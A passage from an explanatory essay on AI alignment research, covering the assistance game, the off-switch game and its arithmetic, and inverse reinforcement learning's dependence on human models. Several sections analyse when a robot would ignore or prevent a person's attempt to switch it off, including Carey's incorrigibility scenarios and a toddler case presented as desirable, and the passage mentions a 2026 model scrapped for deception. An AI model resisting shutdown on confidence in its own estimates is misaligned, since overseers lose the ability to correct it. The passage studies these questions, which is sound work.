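The book goes further and claims that a system trained on human feedback will inevitably learn how to control the people who give that feedback. If Turner is right, this claim is too strong, because we would have no particular reason to expect a policy that had only learned habits to seize control of the ratings.

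### What a losing move shows

Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, lost a match to the program AlphaGo in 2016. According to Russell, Lee played one or more moves that guaranteed defeat, and AlphaGo could detect this in at least some cases. The sensible conclusion is that Lee wanted to win but could not calculate far enough ahead to find the right move. A machine that assumed he was perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose.

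This is easy to see in Go, because everybody knows what the players are trying to do. Ordinary life has no agreed way of winning, and it involves far more decisions. Russell estimates that over a lifetime, a person makes about twenty trillion choices about how to move their muscles. Nobody can choose a whole life by comparing all the alternatives, because even a computer at the limits of physics, running for a year, could list every sequence of English words only up to a length of eleven.

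People limit the options they consider by working within plans, much as Bratman described. Someone typing a sentence thinks about how to finish it, and never about taking a rap course instead. A machine shouldn't infer that they compared the two and preferred typing. Its inferences have to account for which task the person is doing and how that task serves their longer-term aims.

Emotion causes errors that can be informative. In one of Russell's examples, a mother slaps her ten-year-old daughter and may regret it immediately. A machine should usually attribute the slap to anger and poor self-control, without inferring that she enjoys hurting the child. But if she gets angry because her daughter won't do her homework, the anger is good evidence that she cares about the girl's education.

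Memory can also distort preferences. In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, people held a hand in water at 14°C for sixty seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for thirty more seconds at 15°C. When they had to repeat one of the trials, most chose the longer one, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. Kahneman explained this by distinguishing a self that lives through an experience from a self that remembers it and makes the next choice. A machine designed to help people would need a way to determine which self's preferences to satisfy.

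Russell concludes that machines need to understand the mental processes that produce human behaviour, and calls this a very serious research problem. Whether any amount of behaviour could reveal both those processes and a person's aims is a separate difficulty. The book's theorems still mostly assume a rational human. Russell compares this to an engineer's assumption that a beam is perfectly rigid, but says his own assumption is probably much worse.

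### The assistance game

The three principles become mathematics in the assistance game. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues introduced it as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). It is a game between a person H and a robot R, and consists of:

- a set S of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions for each player, A^H and A^R;
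- a rule T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), which gives the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the players take actions a^H and a^R;
- a set Θ of possible preferences, of which the person's actual preferences θ are one member;
- a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ);
- a prior P₀ over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

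Only the person observes θ. Both players choose their actions to maximise the same quantity:

E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ^H, aₜ^R; θ) ]

The sum runs over time steps t. The robot is trying to maximise a quantity that depends on θ without knowing θ, so it has a reason to learn, and the person has a reason to teach it. Nobody has to program in learning or teaching as a separate goal.

Russell explains that the person "knows" θ only in the sense that they act as if they knew it. This is consistent with the argument's starting point, that people are unable to state their objectives. Similarly, most English speakers can hear the difference between "cat" and "cut" without being able to write down a rule for it.

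Russell's book illustrates the teaching with a game about paperclips and staples. Harriet values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55. Her robot knows that the values add up to a dollar, but considers every split equally likely. Harriet first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If she were alone, Harriet would make two staples, worth $1.10. But the robot would take this as a sign that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total of $50.60. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, for a total of $51. She therefore gives up ten cents on her own work to avoid misleading the robot. An observer who assumed that she was working for herself would conclude that she valued the two equally.

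### The value of waiting for an answer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple assistance game in which a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how good it would be for the person. U is the action's value to her, measured so that switching the robot off is worth 0, and the robot has a probability distribution over U. The robot can act at once, which is worth E[U] on average, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer, by telling her the plan and waiting for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

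Suppose she knows whether U is positive and always chooses accordingly. If it is positive, she allows the action and gets U. Otherwise she switches the robot off and gets 0. Either way she gets the larger of the two, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true on average, so:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

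The right-hand side is the most the robot can expect without asking. Deferring is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The extra 3 over acting is the expected harm she prevents.

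Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth 7(1 − e) − 3e, or 7 − 10e. This is more than the 4 that acting is worth only if e is below 0.3. If she pressed the switch at random, e would be 0.5 and deferring would be worth only 2. The robot would learn nothing about U from a random press, so deferring is valuable only because her decision depends on whether the action is good.

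The threshold of 0.3 is also how often the robot would be wrong if it acted alone. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer if the person is wrong less often than it is. A robot that is 95% sure would defer only to someone who is wrong less than 5% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot too certain of what an irrational person wants has less reason to let them switch it off.

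Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it is sometimes desirable for a machine to prevent a person from switching it off, as when a car is driving a toddler to preschool and the toddler can reach a big red button. Their model assumes that people make mistakes less often as the stakes rise, rather than at a fixed rate. The probability of a mistake follows the same logistic curve as the Bradley–Terry formula.

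Mistakes that mostly go in one direction have a different effect. Let c be the probability that she blocks a good action and d the probability that she allows a bad one. Deferring is worth 7 − 7c − 3d. If she approves everything, c is 0 and d is 1, so deferring is worth 4, the same as acting. This could easily happen with the flight to Lisbon. The woman hasn't heard about the air traffic controllers' strike, so if the assistant proposes the £95 flight on Friday afternoon, she will say yes. Her answer would be useful only if the assistant told her about the strike, and the basic game has no move for that.

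### When the prior is wrong

The expectations in the off-switch game use the robot's own probabilities, which may be badly wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs scenarios in which a programmer's error in the robot's set of possible reward functions removes its incentive to follow shutdown commands.

In the example above, suppose the action would do harm, but the programmers have left U = −10 out of the prior. The robot is then certain that U = +10. Acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10(1 − e), so any chance of human error makes acting better. If the person reaches for the switch, the robot can only interpret this as a mistake, and it ignores her by the same calculation that lets a car ignore a toddler.

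Russell recognises that a robot can't learn a preference it has already ruled out. If Harriet values paperclips at 12 cents but the robot is sure that she values them at between 25 and 75, it will gradually become certain that the answer is 25 and stop asking. He proposes that the robot give some probability to every logically possible preference. That is easy enough for one number, but a person may care about things that no designer has thought to list, such as the colour of the sky. Russell suggests that a robot could infer a missing item when it can't otherwise explain somebody's choices, but in 2019 he knew of no working robot that did so.

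Carey prefers systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small module has been verified to work correctly, but also describes difficulties with simple ways of getting such a guarantee. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot playing an assistance game will shut down appropriately under four conditions. Two of these are that the robot knows what the person has observed and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, and both will often fail to hold with real users.

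*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate about whether the robot's uncertainty is "a feature" or "a bug", with Carey on the "bug" side. Both descriptions seem fair, because uncertainty gives a well-designed robot a reason to listen to people but offers little protection against a mistake in the design.

### A machine that has finished learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have objected that this kind of deference is temporary. A machine defers because it can learn from people's decisions. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it will act on its own best estimate.

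This can happen even when the machine is uncertain. Suppose it still gives U = +10 a probability of 0.7 and U = −10 a probability of 0.3, but the person can no longer tell which is true. If she allows the action with probability p regardless of U, deferring is worth 4p, which can't exceed the expected value of 4 from acting immediately. The machine is as unsure as before but has no reason to wait. Russell makes the same mathematical point in *If We Succeed*. When nothing can reduce the uncertainty about an objective, a machine can replace the uncertain objective with a definite average one and behave exactly as the standard model predicts.

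Russell argues that the robot will eventually stop deferring to Harriet. This is harmless if the robot's prior includes her true preferences, because it will come to know them and do what she would have done, so she will never want to switch it off. If the prior excludes them, the robot will stop deferring because it has become certain of something false.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that people and machines may know different things. A robot that knew the woman's preferences perfectly could still need to learn from her that the wedding starts at noon. This helps while people know things the machine doesn't, which may not be long if the machine is much more capable than they are.

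These replies answer Yudkowsky and Soares only if the machine's prior is right. People want an off switch largely in case the design has gone wrong, and if it has, a confident machine would learn nothing from their decision to use the switch.

### The burden on the human model

The off-switch calculation also assumes that the robot knows how often the person makes mistakes. If she is wrong 10% of the time, deferring to her is worth 6. A robot that believed the rate was 35% would value deferring at 3.5, so it would override her and get 4 instead of 6. If she is wrong 40% of the time and the robot believes the rate is 10%, it will defer and get 3 instead of 4. Critics can fairly say that the hard part of the problem is now in modelling the human, because somebody still has to specify how people's aims produce their behaviour, and this may be no easier than specifying the aims.

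Russell's main reply is that people can already learn each other's preferences from behaviour to some extent. Children learn what their parents value by watching them, even though nobody has given them a theory of the human mind. Russell admits that children have an advantage over machines, because they can use their own minds to simulate someone else's. In the book, he suggests starting with the main ways people depart from rationality and studying how to learn preferences from behaviour that shows them.

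The research programme is reasonable, but the theorems don't show that it will succeed. They assume a model of the human, and in the basic game the human's preferences, θ, never change. Real people's preferences do change, and *If We Succeed* lists as an open problem whether the machine should help the present person or the person they will be in thirteen years. Researchers have since trained an assistant on these principles in the video game Minecraft, where the researchers could choose the goals.

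### Russell's regret about the term

OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026, after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell said in an interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview, Russell first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it. (The Ukrainian phrase means "alignment of goals".)

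Russell objects that the term makes people think the only solution is a machine that matches them perfectly and knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. InternetUA also reports that he rejects the idea of alignment as something developers do once before leaving a system to run by itself. This is consistent with the second principle. A machine that knew exactly what people wanted would have little reason to ask them, and one that only seemed to know would be another example of the standard model.

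In the same interview, Russell criticised a proposal from Anthropic's leadership to slow down AI development and called for governments to certify models before release, as they do with passenger aircraft. A certifier would still need a way to tell whether a model serves people's aims, and most of the evidence would come from what people say and do.

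## Can a machine tell a person's mistakes from their aims?

A machine can reliably infer people's aims from what they say and do only if it can allow for their mistakes. Suppose a man passes a kiosk on his way to work and usually buys a packet of cigarettes. He may enjoy smoking and think it worth the risk, or he may want to quit but give in to temptation. A good assistant might order more cigarettes for him in the first case and suggest another route to work in the second, but his purchases look the same in both.

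### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour a reward function that would explain it. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for doing this. One is imitation. If an engineer wants a robot to copy an expert driver, the learned reward only has to produce good driving. The other is to find out what the driver is trying to do, which requires the reward itself to be right.

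Either way, the calculation needs a human model, and most methods use one of three. The simplest is that people always choose the best action. Another is that they earn as much reward as they can while keeping their choices as random as possible, which researchers call maximal causal entropy. The third is Boltzmann-rational choice:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

P(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s, and the sum runs over every action b open to them. Q(s, a) is the value of the action: its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that would follow if the person then acted as well as possible. β measures how reliably they choose well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best action. With two options and β = 1, the equation becomes the Bradley–Terry formula.

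A machine can use the formula to infer whether the man at the kiosk is better off buying. Suppose that buying is worth either 1 more to him than walking past or 1 less, and that the two cases start out equally likely. With β = 1, he would buy on 73% of mornings in the first case and 27% in the second. If he buys on three of four mornings, the probability that he is better off buying rises to 88%. With β = 0.1, the same four mornings would raise it to only 55%, because his choices would be almost random in either case.

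### One set of purchases, several rewards

Over a year he buys on 80% of mornings. The formula fits this rate when β times the difference in value equals log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The machine can't observe β, so the difference in value it infers depends on the β it assumes.

| Assumed β | Inferred value of buying, compared with walking past |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 2.77 |
| −1 | −1.39 |

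The size of the value can affect what the machine does. If he is ill at home, for example, the machine could pay a courier £10 to bring him a packet. If other data have already shown that a pound is worth 0.1 to him, β = 1 makes the packet worth about £13.90 beyond its price, so the machine should send the courier. With β = 2, the packet is worth only £6.90 beyond its price, so the machine should not.

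The last row describes someone who tends to pick whatever is worse for him. The man at the kiosk might say something close to this about himself, though nobody would use it as a model of people in general. His purchases fit all four rows equally well.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour. A planner p applied to a reward function R produces a policy π, so p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's good sense, false beliefs and bad habits. A machine observes π and has to split it into p and R.

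The theorem assumes the easiest case for the machine, in which it has the man's exact policy. This policy specifies what he would do in every situation, including ones that will never arise. The machine can therefore predict that he buys cigarettes and that he would tell his doctor he wants to stop. Asking him more questions wouldn't help, because the machine can already predict his answers.

A reward function that gives him a point for each kiosk receipt he collects fits his behaviour exactly if we pair it with a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. The same is true of every other reward function, so his behaviour can't rule any of them out unless we restrict the planner.

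Three pairs are especially simple:

- **A rational planner with reward R.** R gives him 1 for whatever he actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account he wants to buy cigarettes, and he also wants to tell his doctor that he would like to stop.
- **An anti-rational planner with reward −R.** The planner picks the action with the lowest reward. He hates buying cigarettes and hates confiding in his doctor, and he always does what he hates most.
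- **A fixed habit with zero reward.** He does what he does and cares about none of it.

The second pair also produces π because the two minus signs cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so (−p)(R) = p(−R), and therefore (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The same step turns any explanation of a person's behaviour into one in which they want the opposite.

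Most people might instead say that the man values his health and enjoys a cigarette, but that addiction makes him buy more than he would like. That explanation fits only as well as the other three. A machine that believed the first pair would keep him supplied with cigarettes. One that believed the second would take them away and keep him from his doctor, and one that believed the third would have no reason to do anything for him.

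A machine that doesn't know a person's reward function can do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about machines that receive corrupted rewards. Whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour is at least half the worst loss possible under any policy and any reward function.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

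Scientists deal with a similar problem whenever they draw a curve through some points, since infinitely many curves would fit. They usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would rescue the machine, measuring the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps:

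1. Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy, and this takes only one short instruction. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Each of the three pairs above consists of the policy plus a few short instructions, such as "ignore the reward and do this". They are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program. Whatever the right pair is, its opposite is about equally simple.
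4. The explanation that people would find reasonable needs extra information, such as how strong the man's craving is and which of his actions it distorts. It is probably more complex than the policy.

The first three steps depend on using a reasonable programming language, because somebody could design one in which the right answer was a single character. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgments about rationality vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions. They also point out that nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring aims from behaviour, despite a long search. Even if this step were false, the machine still couldn't tell which explanation was right, because the reasonable one would be about as simple as the others and as its own opposite.

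Armstrong and Mindermann argue that requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would not solve the problem. The requirement would exclude all three simple pairs, since each puts nearly all its complexity into one half. But they say a program could use the fixed habit in some situations and the reward-maximising pair in the rest, dividing the complexity however the rule required.

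The theorem shows that a machine needs at least one assumption about people that it could not have learned by watching them. It leaves open whether people's aims can be known. The practical question is how good the assumption has to be.

### A human model that is slightly wrong

Designers don't usually consider the possibility that a person hates everything they do. They start with a model of human behavior that seems about right and hope that a small error in it will cause only a small error in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found that a small error in the model can, in theory, cause a large error in the reward, but that this did not happen in their experiments.

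The negative theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of observed actions and any human model, one can construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, and who is more likely to take the observed actions than any others, but whose real reward is far from the one the machine infers. This person departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data and almost nowhere else. Real people's mistakes are unlikely to line up with the data in this way.

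Their positive theorem rules out constructions like this with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more popular again. Under this condition:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The divergence measures how far the human model is from the person's real behaviour, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant c comes from the log-concavity condition. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error, so work on better human models is worthwhile. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

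They then collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A machine that modelled them as nearly perfect pilots misjudged where they were trying to land. As the researchers brought the model closer to the players' real behaviour, the error shrank without any sudden failures. This is encouraging, but the machine had to infer only the position of the pad. The setup already assumed that the players wanted to land on it, and nobody can assume that kind of thing about the man at the kiosk.

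Skalse and Abate asked which errors in a model of human behaviour are harmless. If a machine assumes that people always choose the best action, no error is harmless. With the Boltzmann model, the machine can still identify the best behaviour as long as the person's most frequent action in every situation is the best one, whatever pattern their other choices follow. This guarantee covers occasional mistakes of any kind, but not a man who wants to give up smoking and buys cigarettes on 80% of mornings, because his most frequent action is the mistake.

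A stricter requirement is that the machine rank every possible policy correctly, not just find the best one. The ranking is then guaranteed only if the Boltzmann model's sole error is a wrong value of β with the right sign. Such an error multiplies all the inferred values by the same positive factor, which leaves their order unchanged. It mattered in the courier example only because the value of a pound came from another source and so was not multiplied by that factor.

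The man's impatience is much harder to allow for. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a tiny error about how much people discount the future can lead a machine to infer a badly wrong reward. Suppose a cigarette gives the man 10 units of pleasure today and 11 of harm tomorrow, and he multiplies tomorrow's harm by 0.9. Buying is then worth 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 to him, so he buys slightly more often than not. A machine that thinks he multiplies by 0.99 can explain this by inferring a harm of 10, because 10 − 0.99 × 10 is also 0.1. But if he really did multiply by 0.99, buying would be worth 10 − 0.99 × 11 = −0.89, so the machine has mistaken his impatience for a sign that he minds the harm less than he does.

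Raising the stakes makes the error larger. With 100 units of pleasure and 111 of harm, the man behaves as before and the machine still infers a value of 0.1, but the correct value with a discount factor of 0.99 is −9.89. Large enough stakes will produce the same effect however close the two discount factors are. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so a machine is unlikely to start with the right discount factor.

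A machine can also misjudge a person's aims if it is wrong about their beliefs. If the man thinks low-tar cigarettes are harmless, a machine that assumes he knows they are harmful will infer that he doesn't mind the harm.

Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error as the squared distance between two sets of reward parameters. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing what anybody should do, while a very small reward and its negative are close together but lead to opposite actions. They further object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data best and leave it unclear how often log-concavity holds.

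These are fair criticisms, but Skalse and Abate's own results describe the worst case. Their guarantee fails if the machine could confuse a single pair of rewards, even if nobody has ever had either one. They accept that excluding some rewards in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true one isn't excluded. The Lunar Lander experiment worked under such a restriction. The two sets of results are compatible and suggest that machines can infer imperfect people's aims well when designers already know roughly what those people want.

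### Mistakes that reveal more than good choices

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a machine can often infer a person's aims more easily from irrational behaviour than from perfectly rational behaviour, if it knows how the person goes wrong. They simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. In simple artificial environments, every type of bias they tried except a distorted sense of gains and losses could make the reward easier to infer.

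One simulation involved a driver changing lanes, with four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars in much the same way whatever their preferences. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The machine learned almost nothing from the long-sighted drivers. It gave the right preferences a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. With the short-sighted drivers, that probability was about 50%.

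Random error can help a machine infer how strongly a person prefers something. A perfectly rational man who slightly prefers smoking buys cigarettes every day, and so does one who strongly prefers it. If both are Boltzmann-rational, meaning they err less often when the difference in value between options is larger, the first man fails to buy cigarettes more often, and the machine can infer from his lapses how weak his preference is.

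This only works if the machine has the right kind of model of human behaviour. When Chan and colleagues had it treat a systematic bias as random noise, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. It was often much less harmful to assume the right type of bias but the wrong strength. If that carries over to real people, designers could make progress by identifying the main biases without measuring each one exactly.

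Chan and colleagues used simulated people because they needed to know what each person wanted. With real people, a researcher would have to work that out before checking whether the machine had inferred it, which also requires a model of how people behave. If the researcher and the machine shared the same wrong model, the test would give good results and nobody would notice the error. Lunar Lander avoids this problem only because the game sets the goal.

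### Learning the bias along with the aim

One response is to give the machine a list of biases and let it estimate them together with the person's preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the method uses Bayesian inference to detect short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the near future steeply and the distant future less steeply.

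Hyperbolic discounting can explain why someone makes a plan and then breaks it. Suppose the man divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + t, and a cigarette gives him 10 units of pleasure on the day and 16 of harm the day after. The evening before, buying looks bad, because 10/2 − 16/3 is about −0.3. At the kiosk it looks good, because 10 − 16/2 = 2. A machine that allowed only for random error would treat either his plan or his purchase as a slip. The hyperbolic model accounts for both with one set of preferences.

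The approach works only for biases on the list. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to have a machine learn the biases from behaviour on many similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Chan and colleagues add that the method improved very little on the Boltzmann model, which Shah's team attributed to their neural network being more brittle than an exact planning method. A better network might learn more from the same data, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the machine would still need an assumption about people, for instance that they are mostly close to rational.

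People sometimes make fewer mistakes over time because they are learning. Someone new to a film service, for example, may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Russell and a colleague (2026) studied what a machine could infer by watching such a person.

They first considered people whose average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. A very simple method finds what these people like best by assuming it is whatever they chose last. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much they like everything else. A viewer who settles on thrillers may enjoy comedies nearly as much or find them unbearable, and might make the same choices in either case. An assistant would need to know which was true if the service dropped its thrillers.

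The machine can learn more if the viewer is Boltzmann-rational and their estimates of what they like become accurate over time. Such a viewer still watches an occasional comedy, and if the machine knows β, it can work out relative values from how often they choose each genre. Neither model covers someone who never learns, such as a man who underestimates the harm of smoking for thirty years.

### Judging an unfinished piece of work

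Models of human behaviour matter for interpreting ratings as well as actions, because people also have reasons for the ratings they give. The usual method of learning from comparisons between segments of behaviour assumes that people add up the rewards in each segment and tend to prefer the larger sum. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people pay more attention to regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible, and found that regret predicted people's judgments better than the sum of rewards did.

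Two hikers are heading for a hut three hours away, and each hour of walking earns a reward of −1. After an hour, one is two hours from the hut, while the other has taken a wrong turning and is four hours from it. Both have a total reward of −1, so a model based on summed reward predicts that people will be evenly split over who is doing better. The first hiker's regret is 0 and the second's is 2, so the logistic formula based on regret predicts that 88% of people will favour the first. A machine that learned from those judgments but assumed people were adding up rewards might conclude that they simply disliked the second path.

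Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to chains of reasoning. They argue that a person who judges a half-finished solution imagines how it will continue and what else the model could have done. Their method scores a step by the following regret:

regret = V*(s) − Q^μ(s, a)

V*(s) is the value of continuing as well as possible from the current point s. Q^μ(s, a) is the value of taking step a from s and then following μ, the policy of the model that produced the text. Training on this basis improved results on mathematical reasoning and on datasets of human preferences.

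Better results are only indirect evidence of what an annotator is thinking. Kim and colleagues add that a person's judgment may reverse if they imagine a worse continuation. To interpret the judgment, a machine would also have to infer what the person imagined.

A simpler precaution is to ask people for preferences between whole sequences of behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) do this in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, partly to limit the damage from a wrong model of how people judge. Once both hikers have reached the hut, their summed rewards are −3 and −5, and ranking them by regret gives the same order.

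### Is there a rational agent inside?

All these methods treat a person as a set of aims with some errors added, and try to remove the errors. In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this picture in the work of behavioural economists who hoped to work out what people would choose if they reasoned correctly, and then help them get it. Infante and his colleagues argued that this assumes a rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that a faulty psychology keeps it from expressing, though nobody has shown that such an agent exists.

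Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. She knows everything relevant about both and makes no error of logic. Her choice depends on the layout, which seems a poor reason to prefer either. But removing the layout's influence doesn't uncover a preference for one of them, and she may just take whatever is in front of her.

This objection goes further than the planner theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that too many reward functions fit a person's behaviour, but if Infante and his colleagues are right, there may be no correct one to find. The man wants to stop smoking when he is at the surgery but wants a cigarette when he is at the kiosk. Calling his wish for a cigarette a mistake may be sensible, but it is a judgment about how he ought to live, and the machine's builders would be making it for him.

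People constantly judge each other to be irrational, and they often agree on these judgments. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

Even two modest assumptions would help interpret the smoker's behavior. The first is that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the anti-rational explanation that he hates everything he does. The second is that what someone says calmly and repeatedly counts for more than what they do while craving nicotine, so his remarks to the doctor outweigh some of his purchases. Most people would probably accept both.

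Facts about how a person reaches a decision could also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and chooses to stay in the hand. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and hoping to lose so that he feels good. Her move is the same either way, but her reasoning differs. If she stays in because her cards suggest that she will win, she wants the money. If she ignores her cards and stays in because his confidence suggests that she will lose, she wants to please him. But even an observer who could look inside her head would need assumptions about which brain states stood for the cards and which for Bob.

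The reply seems good enough for many everyday cases. Hardly anyone thinks a person who clicks the wrong button meant to, and a machine can act on that without a theory of the inner self. The reply is weaker where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which participants couldn't agree on the rational choice between gambles. In such cases, any assumption a designer picks favours some people's judgments over others'.

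The choice matters because a machine that models a person as irrational may have a reason to override their decisions, as in the off-switch game. The man at the kiosk would presumably want a say in which of his two wishes counted, but his answer might depend on whether somebody asked him at the kiosk or at the surgery.

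## Do annotators' answers record preferences at all?

Unlike the man at the kiosk, who has two strong but conflicting wishes, annotators often rate things they have no stake in and have never thought about. RLHF still treats their answers as preferences. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) divide this into three assumptions: that the annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers of people who disagree recovers the truth. Other researchers have already criticised the third. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two, drawing on about sixty years of behavioural research.

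### Answers without opinions

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, researchers asked the same group of Americans about public policy. On several issues, a person's answer in one round poorly predicted their answer in the next. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, concluded that many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the results can change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

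Asking a yes-or-no question twice identifies only some of the people who lack a firm opinion. Suppose 30 people in 100 have a firm opinion and the other 70 answer at random. The 30 will give the same answer twice, but about 35 of the others will too, by chance, so about 65 people will look consistent. Similarly, an annotator who picks between two responses at random will repeat the choice half the time.

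*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) used the same surveys as Converse to reject his thesis that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. Its main objection was that people's answers can vary over time even when they have an attitude. Someone who mildly favours a policy might say yes three times out of four, and a researcher who asked only twice could easily mistake that person for someone with no opinion.

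### Preferences that depend on the question

Even people who care about the outcome can give answers that depend on how they are asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between two bets and later put a price on each. One bet offered a better chance of winning and the other a bigger prize. For example, one might offer an 80% chance of £10 and the other a 20% chance of £40, each worth £8 on average. People who chose the bet with the better chance of winning often put a higher price on the other bet.

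Lichtenstein and Slovic explained that people setting a price start from the prize and adjust downward for the risk, so the size of the prize has the most influence on the price. People choosing between bets have no such starting point. They later found the same reversals in a Las Vegas casino, among experienced gamblers playing for real money.

Developers face a similar problem when they collect scores and use them as choices. In PRISM, the dataset of feedback from 1,500 people, participants scored each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) justifies this design partly on the grounds that researchers can convert scores into rankings. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants, who talked to four models at once and then both scored and ranked them. The model with the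 highest score was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, far more than the 25% expected by chance, but in nearly a third of trials the favourite depended on the method.

The returning participants seemed much steadier about their general wishes. When they reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed it still reflected their preferences. People probably agree easily with their own words, but they may well have stable views about AI in general and unstable ones about a particular paragraph.

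People's choices also change with how a problem is framed, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1981. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, which convey the same information but lead to different choices. Slovic argued that people often don't have a complete set of preferences to look up, and instead construct a preference when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind.

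### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues use these findings to sort annotators' answers into four kinds:

- A non-attitude comes from someone with no preference to report. Developers should discard it or give it little weight.
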